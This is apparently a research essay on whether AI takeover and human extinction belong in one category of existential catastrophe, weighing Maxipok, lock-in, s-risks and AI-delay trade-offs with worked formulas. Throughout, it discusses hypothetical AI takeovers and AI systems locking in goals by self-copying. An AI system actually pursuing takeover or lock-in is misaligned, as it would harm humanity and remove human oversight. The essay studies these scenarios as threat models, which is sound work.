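However, if the best futures are far better under the valorium theory than under its rivals, that theory could dominate the average even if it is unlikely to be true. MacAskill and Assadi answer that philosophers have no agreed way to compare amounts of value between moral theories. They add that the reasoning has no stopping point. Someone who gives extra weight to a theory because the best uses are a thousand times better under it should give even more to one under which they are a hundred thousand times better, since it is hard to be a hundred times more confident in the first.

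These objections make it hard to be confident in Dichotomy, but they don't show how often Maxipok would give bad advice.

### Whether only extinction lasts

Someone could reject Dichotomy and still defend Maxipok by arguing that only existential catastrophes have permanent effects. On this view, the effects of wars, dictatorships and changes in values would eventually fade, so preventing existential catastrophes would be the only way to improve the distant future.

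MacAskill and Assadi point out that a person who defends Maxipok by claiming that the effects of everything except extinction fade should instead follow a narrower rule, which they call Max-PS. This rule is to maximise the probability that the civilisation humans started will survive. An AI takeover would not end that civilisation even if it killed every human, so Max-PS gives no reason to prevent a takeover or to work on aligning AI with human aims, although Ord gives alignment work the highest priority.

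The two philosophers think lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. Advanced AI systems could enforce a constitution indefinitely by making exact copies of themselves and checking their goals against stored backups. Groups that settle other star systems might also be able to defend them against much stronger attackers because the distances are so great. Even a short dictatorship could matter if the dictator used ten years in power to secure twenty more and gained control of advanced AI in that time.

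In *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, an online debate hosted by Tremlett (2025), Andreas Mogensen said that extinction is stable by nature, while improvements to values and institutions can easily fade unless something locks them in. His gut feeling was that extinction this century is at least as likely as lock-in, though he had not thought about it much. But anyone who calls AI takeover an existential catastrophe already accepts that at least one kind of lock-in is possible, so they cannot consistently defend Maxipok by doubting lasting effects in general.

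### The reply that bad lock-ins already count

Cotton-Barratt, in *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, objects that it makes little sense to call Maxipok false, because it is a heuristic. He would judge it by whether it gives good answers more often than the other rules people might adopt. He considers the precise version in *Beyond Existential Risk* much stronger than the original, and doubts that he would have accepted it even when he broadly believed in Maxipok. He also argues that to replace the rule, people would need more than proof that better actions exist. They would need practical guidance for finding those actions, and an argument that looking for them works better than following Maxipok.

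He also proposes a weaker form of Dichotomy. He suggests that most lock-ins that predictably move civilisation away from the best outcomes leave it with less than 10 percent of the value it could otherwise have had, which would make them existential catastrophes themselves. Bostrom had made a similar point to Beckstead, writing that becoming permanently locked into a "radically suboptimal state" is already an existential risk.

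This is a good reply to many examples of harmful lock-in. If the strong world government reduced the future's value by 95 percent instead of 5, forming it would be an existential catastrophe. Someone following Maxipok would compare that near-certain catastrophe with a 1 percent risk of extinction and refuse to form the government. The original example works as an objection only because the loss is small. Cotton-Barratt accepts some exceptions, such as an even split of the universe between a civilisation that uses its share well and one that does not, but thinks the weaker claim could still guide many decisions.

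The reply puts more kinds of outcome into the category, so it depends even more on those outcomes being about equally bad. If they all had between 0 and 10 percent of the possible value, treating them as equal would cause few errors. But a lock-in that creates great suffering could be far below zero, and extinction could be far above 10 percent if another civilisation would use the resources humans left behind. Cotton-Barratt's proposal is about how bad lock-ins are, so it doesn't settle how extinction compares with them.

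### How much a catastrophe leaves

MacAskill and Assadi measure all value relative to a world in which a catastrophe is certain, which they set at zero. This is enough for their argument against Maxipok, but neither existential impact nor trajectory impact then includes the benefit of making a catastrophe less bad.

The formula below extends theirs and does not appear in their paper. Let R be the expected value that remains if a catastrophe happens. The expected value of the future is then P × K + (1 − P) × R, and an action x changes it by

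(Px − Pb) × (Kb − Rb) + Px × (Kx − Kb) + (1 − Px) × (Rx − Rb).

The first term is the value of making a catastrophe less likely, and it is smaller when catastrophes leave more behind. The middle term is the trajectory impact, which is unchanged. The last term is the value of making a catastrophe less bad. If every catastrophe leaves nothing behind, R is always zero and the formula becomes the one MacAskill and Assadi use.

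An action can change R in two ways. It can improve what happens after a particular catastrophe, for example by giving AIs better values in case they take over. It can also shift risk between extinction and takeover, which changes R if the two leave different amounts of value, even if neither outcome becomes better or worse.

A replacement civilisation also makes Dichotomy harder to maintain. Suppose a good future is worth 1, extinction leaves 0.75 because another civilisation uses the resources, and a takeover leaves 0 because the AIs use all the resources for nothing of value. The difference that life originating from humans makes is then 0.25 in the good future, 0 in extinction and −0.75 in a takeover. These values form three clusters, and takeover is three times as far from extinction as the good future is.

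### A delay that trades one risk for the other

Suppose a government can delay the development of advanced AI. The delay would give researchers more time to make AI safe, lowering the probability of takeover by one percentage point. But it would also leave people facing other dangers, such as engineered pandemics, for longer without the help of advanced AI, raising the probability of extinction by two points. The numbers are invented, and a good future is worth 1.

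Someone who counts only existential catastrophes should reject the delay, since it raises the total probability of such catastrophes by one percentage point. The table shows what happens when the two outcomes have separate values. The last three columns are in hundredths of the value of a good future.

| Value left by extinction | Value left by takeover | Gain from less takeover | Loss from more extinction | Net effect of delay |
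|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| 0 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 2 | −1.15 |

The 0.75 comes from MacAskill's rough estimates of the chances of a replacement civilisation, assuming it would be as good as ours. The 0.15 is the low figure from Barnett's ranking of AI futures. Delay is worthwhile at 0.75, even though it makes a catastrophe more likely, but at 0.15 it is slightly worse than a simple count of catastrophes would suggest.

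The longer formula shows where the difference comes from. Assume that without the delay the probability of takeover is 10 percent and that of extinction 2 percent. With the delay they are 9 and 4 percent, so P falls from 0.88 to 0.87, while K stays at 1. By coincidence, the average catastrophe leaves 0.125 before the delay in both of the last two rows. The term for the probability of catastrophe is therefore the same in both:

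−0.01 × (1 − 0.125) = −0.00875.

The two cases differ only in the last term, which Maxipok does not include, so that term accounts for the whole disagreement about whether to delay. If extinction leaves a value of 0.75 and takeover leaves none, the delay raises the value left by an average catastrophe from 0.125 to about 0.231, which adds 0.01375 and makes the total +0.005. If extinction leaves none and takeover leaves 0.15, the delay lowers that average to about 0.104, which subtracts 0.00275 and makes the total −0.0115.

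The delay is worthwhile if a takeover is more than twice as bad as extinction, because it adds two points of extinction risk for each point of takeover risk it removes. With the 0.75 figure, a takeover is four times as bad, since it loses 1 and extinction loses 0.25. With the 0.15 figure, it is only 0.85 times as bad. (These ratios compare each outcome with the good future, whereas Greaves's loss ratio starts from the present expected value.)

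A reader of Forethought's summary raised a different difficulty, that nobody knows whether slowing AI or pressing ahead would reduce existential risk more. In the example, this is uncertainty about the one-point and two-point figures, and assigning separate values to extinction and takeover would not remove it. But people who agreed on both probabilities could still disagree about the delay if they valued the two outcomes differently, and more research on how likely each catastrophe is would not resolve that disagreement.

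### Barnett's case against delay

In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) argues that grouping the two outcomes has distorted the debate about AI policy. Bostrom argued that even a tiny reduction in extinction risk is worth more than faster technological progress, since extinction would prevent more than 10^23 future lives. Barnett accepts this for an asteroid that permanently ends complex life on Earth, but argues that AIs that killed everyone could build their own civilisation and spread through space. He calls this a "catastrophe of replacement" and considers it a disaster for the eight billion people alive now, but not an astronomical one.

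He then weighs those lives against the lives that faster medical progress could save. He thinks delaying AI by a year would clearly be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of human extinction by ten percentage points. Delaying it by a decade to lower the risk by one point would not be, in his view, because nearly a billion people who might otherwise have lived would die of disease and ageing. The arithmetic supports both judgements if only present lives count. With eight billion people alive, lowering the risk by ten points would prevent 800 million expected deaths, compared with perhaps 100 million deaths from a year's delay. Lowering it by one point would prevent 80 million, compared with nearly a billion deaths from a decade's delay.

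If the loss were instead 10^23 lives, cutting the risk by one percentage point would save 10^21 lives in expectation, and the ten-year delay would be an easy choice. So the answer depends on whether AI takeover belongs in the same category as the asteroid. Barnett is right that the asteroid figure does not automatically apply to AI.

But the loss from a takeover may still extend beyond people alive today. If the AI civilisation were just 1 percent less valuable than a human-led future of 10^23 lives, the long-run loss would be equivalent to 10^21 lives, and reducing takeover risk by one percentage point would be worth 10^19 lives. Ignoring that loss requires believing either that the two civilisations would be almost exactly equal in value or that nobody can predictably influence which one comes about.

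Barnett relies mainly on unpredictability. He argues that supporters of delay must show that it would permanently improve the future rather than just postpone an inevitable transition to AI control. He also doubts that a pause would make AI much safer, because planes, cars and anaesthesia became safer through wide use. His disagreement with MacAskill and Assadi is therefore largely about whether people can influence what gets locked in. All three think AI takeover is a different kind of loss from an asteroid impact. Barnett concludes that the distant future should carry little weight in the decision, while MacAskill and Assadi conclude that it deserves attention beyond preventing catastrophes.

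### Improving the outcome of a takeover

During the debate Tremlett hosted, MacAskill listed four things people could work on: ensuring that intelligent life from Earth has a future at all, making human-controlled futures better, making AI-controlled futures better, and making human-controlled futures more likely. Most AI safety work aims to make human control more likely. Work to improve AI-controlled futures would contribute to the last term of the longer formula.

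The debate was about whether to prioritize preventing extinction or improving the future, and extinction was defined as the end of all intelligent life from Earth. MacAskill observed that under this definition, most AI safety work counted as improving the future, even for someone whose main aim was to stop AIs from killing all humans. Tremlett had wanted a world of unconscious AIs without humans to count as extinction. The same project could therefore count as preventing extinction or as improving the future, depending on whether the AIs it was meant to stop would be conscious.

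Suppose the probability of takeover is 10 percent, and a takeover would leave 0.15 of the value of a future without one. One programme lowers the probability to 9 percent, which gains 0.01 × 0.85 = 0.0085. Another leaves the probability unchanged but raises the value left after a takeover to 0.30, which gains 0.10 × 0.15 = 0.015. The second programme does almost twice as much good, but it is worth nothing under Maxipok, because a takeover that leaves 0.30 is still a catastrophe by most definitions. If the programme raised the value enough to cross the threshold, it would count under Maxipok as removing the entire 10 percent risk.

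Preventing the worst takeovers can be as valuable as preventing a catastrophe that leaves nothing. If takeover had a 10% chance of happening and one takeover in 50 led to a future worth −10, halving that share would gain 0.10 × 0.01 × 10 = 0.01, as much as cutting the risk of a catastrophe that leaves nothing by one percentage point.

MacAskill thinks that work on making a misaligned AI's future somewhat better will remain extremely neglected. The United States government values a statistical life at around 10 million dollars, which suggests to him that Americans would be willing to pay over a trillion dollars for a 0.1 percentage point reduction in the risk of a catastrophe that killed them all. He expects almost no comparable interest in improving a misaligned AI's future. Tremlett doubted that a figure officials use for much smaller trade-offs applies to extinction at all.

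MacAskill also argues that causes differ less in tractability than in importance or neglectedness. Work on AI takeover seemed nearly hopeless to him a decade earlier, before researchers and new organisations made it practical. This is a reason to explore ways to improve the outcome of a takeover, but it isn't evidence that anyone can already do so. Developers would have to influence the values of AIs that they had, by assumption, failed to control. This work could also do harm if it made people less careful about preventing takeovers.

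### When grouping does little harm

Let one project lower the probability of extinction by a points and another, at the same cost, lower the probability of takeover by b points. Under Maxipok, the better project is the one with the larger number. If extinction leaves Re and takeover leaves Rt, the real comparison is between a × (1 − Re) and b × (1 − Rt). The two methods disagree only if b ÷ a lies between 1 and

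(1 − Re) ÷ (1 − Rt).

| Value left by extinction | Value left by takeover | Values of b ÷ a for which Maxipok favours the wrong project |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.15 | 1 to 1.18 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 to 1 |
| 0 | −4 | 0.2 to 1 |

If the residual values are close, as in the top row, putting takeover and extinction in one category does almost no harm. Following Maxipok leads to the wrong project only when the takeover project lowers risk by up to 18 percent more than the extinction project, and nobody can estimate such effects that precisely.

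Grouping is also harmless if the projects differ enough in how much they reduce risk. Suppose one project removes a hundredth of a one-in-a-million chance of extinction from an asteroid, and another removes a hundredth of a 10 percent chance of takeover. The takeover project lowers risk by 100,000 times as many percentage points, so it is the better choice in every row of the table. A large difference in tractability has the same effect.

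Some work reduces both risks. In Tremlett's debate, one participant asked what people would do differently if they prioritized improving the future over preventing extinction. Another found it surprisingly hard to think of important examples. Making the transition to advanced AI more careful would help with both goals. But he thought methods for controlling AI systems would look more promising to someone focused on extinction, and work on the rights of digital minds to someone focused on improving the future.

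Grouping does the most damage when a choice raises one risk and lowers the other. A funder who picks the less valuable of two useful projects still does some good. If extinction leaves 0.75 of the future's value and takeover leaves none, removing two points of extinction risk gains half as much as removing one point of takeover risk. In the reverse of the delay example, speeding up AI removes two points of extinction risk and adds one point of takeover risk. Someone following Maxipok would speed up AI because that makes catastrophe less likely, and the expected value of the future would fall by 0.005. A decision about the pace of AI development can go wrong in this way because it affects both risks, whereas a grant to track asteroids affects only one.

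## Proposals to divide or replace the category

Anyone who wants to distinguish extinction from takeover can use narrower terms, classify outcomes differently, or report numbers without a category. Greaves describes a trade-off that applies to each option. She calls a definition purely descriptive if it uses no evaluative concepts. "The death of all humans" is descriptive, while "the loss of most of the future's value" is evaluative. Naming the events its author thinks matter most makes an evaluative definition more descriptive and informative, but the new definition usually covers less and depends on the author's beliefs about which events those are.

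### Saying "extinction risk"

Although Cotton-Barratt and Ord proposed a broad definition of existential catastrophe, they advise people to say "extinction risk" whenever that term will work. "Existential risk" is jargon, whereas everyone understands extinction, and all the definitions often classify outcomes the same way. The advice suits a discussion of asteroids, but in a discussion of AI it leaves no name for case 4, where a few powerless humans survive.

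Even the narrower term "extinction" is unclear unless writers specify what would go extinct. *Discussion Thread* records comments from the public vote that accompanied Tremlett's 2025 debate, which defined "extinction" as the end of all intelligent life from Earth. One voter thought this changed the word's meaning so much that they ignored the definition and voted fairly strongly for preventing extinction. Another accepted the definition and voted the other way because, like MacAskill, they counted most work on AI risk as improving the future.

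When the organisers considered counting a world of unconscious AIs as extinct, a participant objected to bringing moral judgements into a descriptive question. People who do not believe in objective moral truths might never agree on what counted as extinction. The participant also asked whether such a world would stop being extinct if a small part of the AI system had a little moral value. The term "human extinction" avoids the problem, provided that people also agree on which descendants count as human.

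### Separating whether there is a future from how good it is

Ord divides existential catastrophes into extinction and "failed continuation", in which humanity survives but loses its potential. In *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions*, Arepo (2022) objects that the second category includes civilisations that spread to the stars but contain much less well-being than they could have, and that it is unclear how large the shortfall must be to count. Arepo would ask separately how much future life there will be and how good it will be. Arepo argues that categories should mark differences in kind, like the one between plants and animals, rather than differences of degree, like the one between mountains and hills.

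Arepo also thinks the standard term favours one side of a moral dispute. Under it, even the universal adoption of a population ethics that doesn't call for vast numbers of people would count as an existential catastrophe, because humanity might then live happily on Earth and never settle space. Arepo strongly favours a population ethics that does call for vast numbers, but does not want the terminology to presuppose it.

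Arepo also argues that the idea of an "unrecoverable" state is unnecessary. A collapse or dictatorship that confines humanity to Earth does most of its damage by making humanity die out much sooner than it would have if it had settled space, so people can treat it as premature extinction. This argument doesn't extend to AIs that take over and settle space. Arepo concedes that it doesn't extend to a totalitarian government that rules the universe until the universe ends, and would treat that outcome as a matter of quality.

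The split clearly separates the extinctions in cases 1 and 2 from case 5, where AIs build a fairly good civilisation, and case 6, where they create vast suffering. Case 3 is harder to place because a civilisation of machines continues after the last human dies, but it contains no well-being if none of the machines can feel anything. It belongs with case 5 if the test is whether civilisation continues, and with case 2 if the test is whether any lives remain that can go well or badly.

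Separate answers about quantity and quality also don't always combine into a correct total. Suppose that without a takeover there would be 4 trillion lives with an average well-being of 4, for a total of 16 trillion. After a takeover there would be, with equal probability, either 10 trillion lives with an average of 1 or 1 trillion lives with an average of 10. Someone who looked only at the expected number of lives and the expected average would think the takeover had improved the future, because both rise to 5.5 (trillion, for the number of lives), but the expected total falls to 10 trillion.

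### Takeover as a trajectory change

The term "trajectory change" comes from the 2013 essay by Beckstead to which Bostrom replied. Beckstead pictured the world's development as a set of graphs of wealth, happiness, science and other important things over time. He distinguished actions that alter these graphs for a very long time from actions that bring benefits soon or merely speed up development. The most obvious benefits of Edison's light bulb came from having it sooner, since someone else would have invented it later. By contrast, the rise of Christianity changed the trajectory, because its particular moral ideas still influence the world and might otherwise never have become part of a dominant religion.

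Beckstead also applied this thinking to AI. In an online discussion, he mentioned a talk in which he had recommended treating AI as an issue of long-term path dependence or lock-in rather than as a global catastrophic risk. Path dependence means that something that could easily have gone differently becomes hard to change, as happened with the QWERTY keyboard. Treating AI this way puts the focus on who or what will control the future, which matters even if a takeover kills nobody.

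"Trajectory change" has since acquired a second meaning. Beckstead counted preventing an existential catastrophe as an extreme trajectory change, and the loss of a much-loved species of dolphin as a small one. In his sense, all six cases are trajectory changes, including the two extinctions without takeover. Later writers often reserve the term for lasting changes that are not existential catastrophes. The "trajectory impact" in Forethought's formula measures only how an action changes futures without a catastrophe. A person who calls AI takeover a trajectory change could therefore mean that its effects last, or that it is not an existential catastrophe. Cases 3 and 4, where the AIs create nothing of value, fit only the first meaning. Neither meaning specifies the size of the change, so the term could cover both case 6 and the loss of a dolphin species.

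### Risks of astronomical suffering

Suffering risks, or s-risks, are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. Aird (2020), in *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes*, calls the event itself a suffering catastrophe. The diagrams show that s-risks partly overlap with existential risks, correcting the mistakes of treating them as entirely separate or as a subset. An event could fall into both categories if, for example, an AI caused human extinction and then ran huge numbers of detailed simulations containing beings that suffer. A future could also contain astronomical suffering without being an existential catastrophe. Aird quotes an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk, an organisation that studies s-risks, in which a quarter of the universe is filled with suffering and three quarters with happiness.

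Whether that future is better than an empty universe depends on how much suffering matters. If the suffering and happiness are equally intense, and suffering counts w times as much, its value is

0.75 − 0.25 × w,

which is positive only if w is less than 3. In a footnote in Forethought's collection on better futures, MacAskill tentatively gives suffering about 4 to 10 times as much weight as happiness. With those weights, the future in the example is worse than nothing. On a strongly suffering-focused view, Aird notes, anything short of nearly eliminating suffering might be an existential catastrophe.

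The definition of an s-risk has changed too. The earlier version required much more suffering than has ever existed on Earth. Taken literally, it included a galaxy-wide utopia whose inhabitants sometimes had headaches. Lukas Gloor, who had worked at the Center on Long-Term Risk, explained that this put people off because it seemed to imply that someone ought to prevent the utopia. The newer version requires an amount of suffering that is significant compared with the suffering people should expect in the future. This excludes the utopia, but whether an outcome counts as an s-risk now depends on how much suffering people expect. An optimist might count a takeover as an s-risk, while a pessimist who already expected far more suffering might not count the same takeover.

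The category is most useful for separating case 6 from takeovers that leave almost nothing of value. It does not distinguish a pandemic that kills everyone from case 4. Aird speculates that extinction itself could be a suffering catastrophe if humans could have relieved vast suffering elsewhere in the universe. Arepo recommends naming the particular scenario, such as the systematic oppression of animals, and stating the moral view behind any claim that it is a suffering catastrophe.

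### Surviving and Flourishing

MacAskill (2025), in *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, introduces a model with two factors. "Surviving" is the probability of avoiding a future of nearly zero value, and "Flourishing" is how good the future will be if people avoid one, as a share of the best feasible future. The expected value of the future is roughly their product. If Surviving is 80 percent and Flourishing is 10 percent, that is

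0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08.

Guaranteeing survival would raise the result from 0.08 to 0.10. Perfecting the futures in which people survive would raise it to 0.80, a gain 36 times as large.

Despite its name, Surviving treats extinction and takeover alike. MacAskill states that humanity fails to survive if a biological catastrophe kills everyone, or if a valueless superintelligence disempowers humans but leaves them alive. He thinks people often use "existential catastrophe" this way in practice. Case 4 therefore stays in the same category as the sterilised Earth in case 2.

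A supplement to Forethought's collection sets the boundary. A future has nearly zero value if it is within 0.1 percentage points of zero, on a scale where the best feasible future is 100 percent. This is a strict test. If a human-led future would achieve 10 percent of the best feasible value, a takeover has to destroy about 99 percent of that to count as not surviving. Greenblatt guessed that AIs in control might achieve 10 to 30 percent as much as humans would. A future like that would achieve 1 to 3 percent of the best feasible value, so it would count as surviving, with little flourishing. (His range may be an average over futures that differ greatly, in which case many takeovers could still fall below the line.)

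Forethought acknowledges that counting some takeovers as failures to survive and others as poor flourishing can be unintuitive. It considered dividing futures by whether humans control them, but found that line very blurry. It also expected futures without human control to have some value, and thought that some people should be trying to increase that value.

Suffering risks are classified under Flourishing, so the takeover in case 6 counts as surviving, but with a negative value. The pandemic in case 1 leaves a considerable chance of surviving, because another species might rebuild civilisation.

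Read literally, the definition would also count a takeover by worthless AIs as surviving if it displaced aliens who would have used the resources well, because its effect would be far below zero rather than close to it. The supplement avoids this by setting the zero point at such a takeover. But human extinction would then seem to score above zero if such aliens would replace humanity. When a good replacement is likely, no single zero point is close to both outcomes.

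The table compares how the proposals treat the six cases. It leaves out trajectory change, since all six qualify in Beckstead's original sense.

| Case | Human extinction? | Does civilisation continue, and how good is it? | Suffering catastrophe? | Surviving and Flourishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pandemic kills all humans, other animals survive | Yes | No, unless another civilisation replaces it | Not in itself | Some chance of surviving, through another species |
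| 2. Event sterilises the Earth | Yes | No, unless aliens arrive | Not in itself | Not surviving |
| 3. AIs kill everyone and create nothing of value | Yes | Yes, but worth nothing | No | Not surviving |
| 4. The same AIs keep a few powerless humans | No | Yes, but worth almost nothing | No | Not surviving |
| 5. AIs build a civilisation with much well-being, but far less than was possible | Only if no humans survive | Yes, with reduced quality | Only if it also contains vast suffering | Surviving, with less flourishing |
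| 6. AIs create suffering on a vast scale | Only if no humans survive | Yes, with negative quality | Yes | Surviving, with negative flourishing |

### Reporting probabilities and losses

The most radical proposal is to drop the yes-or-no category and report how likely each outcome is and how much would be lost. Arepo's argument for terms based on expected value lends support to this, since anyone choosing between catastrophes needs such estimates whatever the category is called.

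This approach also lets people agree about facts while disagreeing about values. In the example below, which uses invented numbers, a forecaster publishes three probabilities and two readers add their own estimates of the losses. Each reader uses a scale on which 100 is the loss from an extinction that leaves nothing. The first reader cares about the long-term future and expects a replacement civilisation to preserve much of that future's value after a pandemic. The second counts only people alive now and assumes that survivors of a takeover would live fairly well.

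| Outcome | Probability | Loss for the first reader | Loss for the second reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic kills everyone | 1% | 25 | 100 |
| AI takeover kills everyone | 3% | 100 | 100 |
| AI takeover leaves people alive | 6% | 100 | 20 |
| Expected loss | | 9.25 | 5.2 |

A takeover that leaves people alive accounts for 65 percent of the first reader's expected loss and 23 percent of the second's. The second reader might not have agreed to count all three outcomes in a single figure for existential catastrophe.

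The drawback is that someone has to estimate the losses. Estimates of a takeover's probability are uncertain, but estimates of the value that would remain afterward are often little more than first guesses, and printing them in a table can make them look more reliable than they are. Forecasters could publish only the probabilities, with a precise description of each outcome, and let readers estimate the losses. Forecasters would still have to separate takeovers that lead to great suffering from other takeovers.

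### What the broad term is still good for

Greaves points out that many of the new technologies that could cause extinction could also cause other, similarly bad disasters. A term that covers them all helps people plan when they don't know which disaster to expect. For example, a regulator can require developers to show that they can control an AI without first predicting whether an uncontrolled one would kill people or keep them alive. In both cases, there may be no later chance to correct the mistake.

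Arepo objects that the word "existential" is odd for outcomes in which humanity goes on existing. Greaves has some sympathy with this but replies that people could change the word and still need the concept. She suggests that the word may even be defensible, because a flourishing future would fail to exist.

The broad concept also gives a shared term to people with different values, such as someone who dreads a permanent dictatorship more than extinction and someone who mainly fears extinction. They may still disagree about particular outcomes, such as happy AIs replacing humanity, which might happen in case 5. Under an evaluative definition, they may dispute whether this is an existential catastrophe, though they agree that any such catastrophe would be terrible. A descriptive definition that includes every takeover settles that question, but they may dispute whether the outcome is bad.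 Greaves thinks neither kind of disagreement is clearly better for useful discussion.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord suggested to her that a purely descriptive definition might have advantages. For example, it could make the subject easier to raise in scientific settings that discourage talk of values. She would keep the evaluative concept and use it to motivate separate, more neutral studies of particular events, such as lock-in through AI.

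The narrower term "human extinction" may win more public support. In the debate Tremlett hosted, one participant argued that preventing extinction would attract a broader coalition than changing the long-term trajectory, and MacAskill agreed with that framing. But an appeal limited to extinction omits takeovers that leave people alive, which Greenblatt and MacAskill both consider the more likely kind. A government strategy could use "existential catastrophe" to explain why both dangers call for caution, and refer separately to "human extinction" and "AI takeover" when it gives probabilities or sets budgets.
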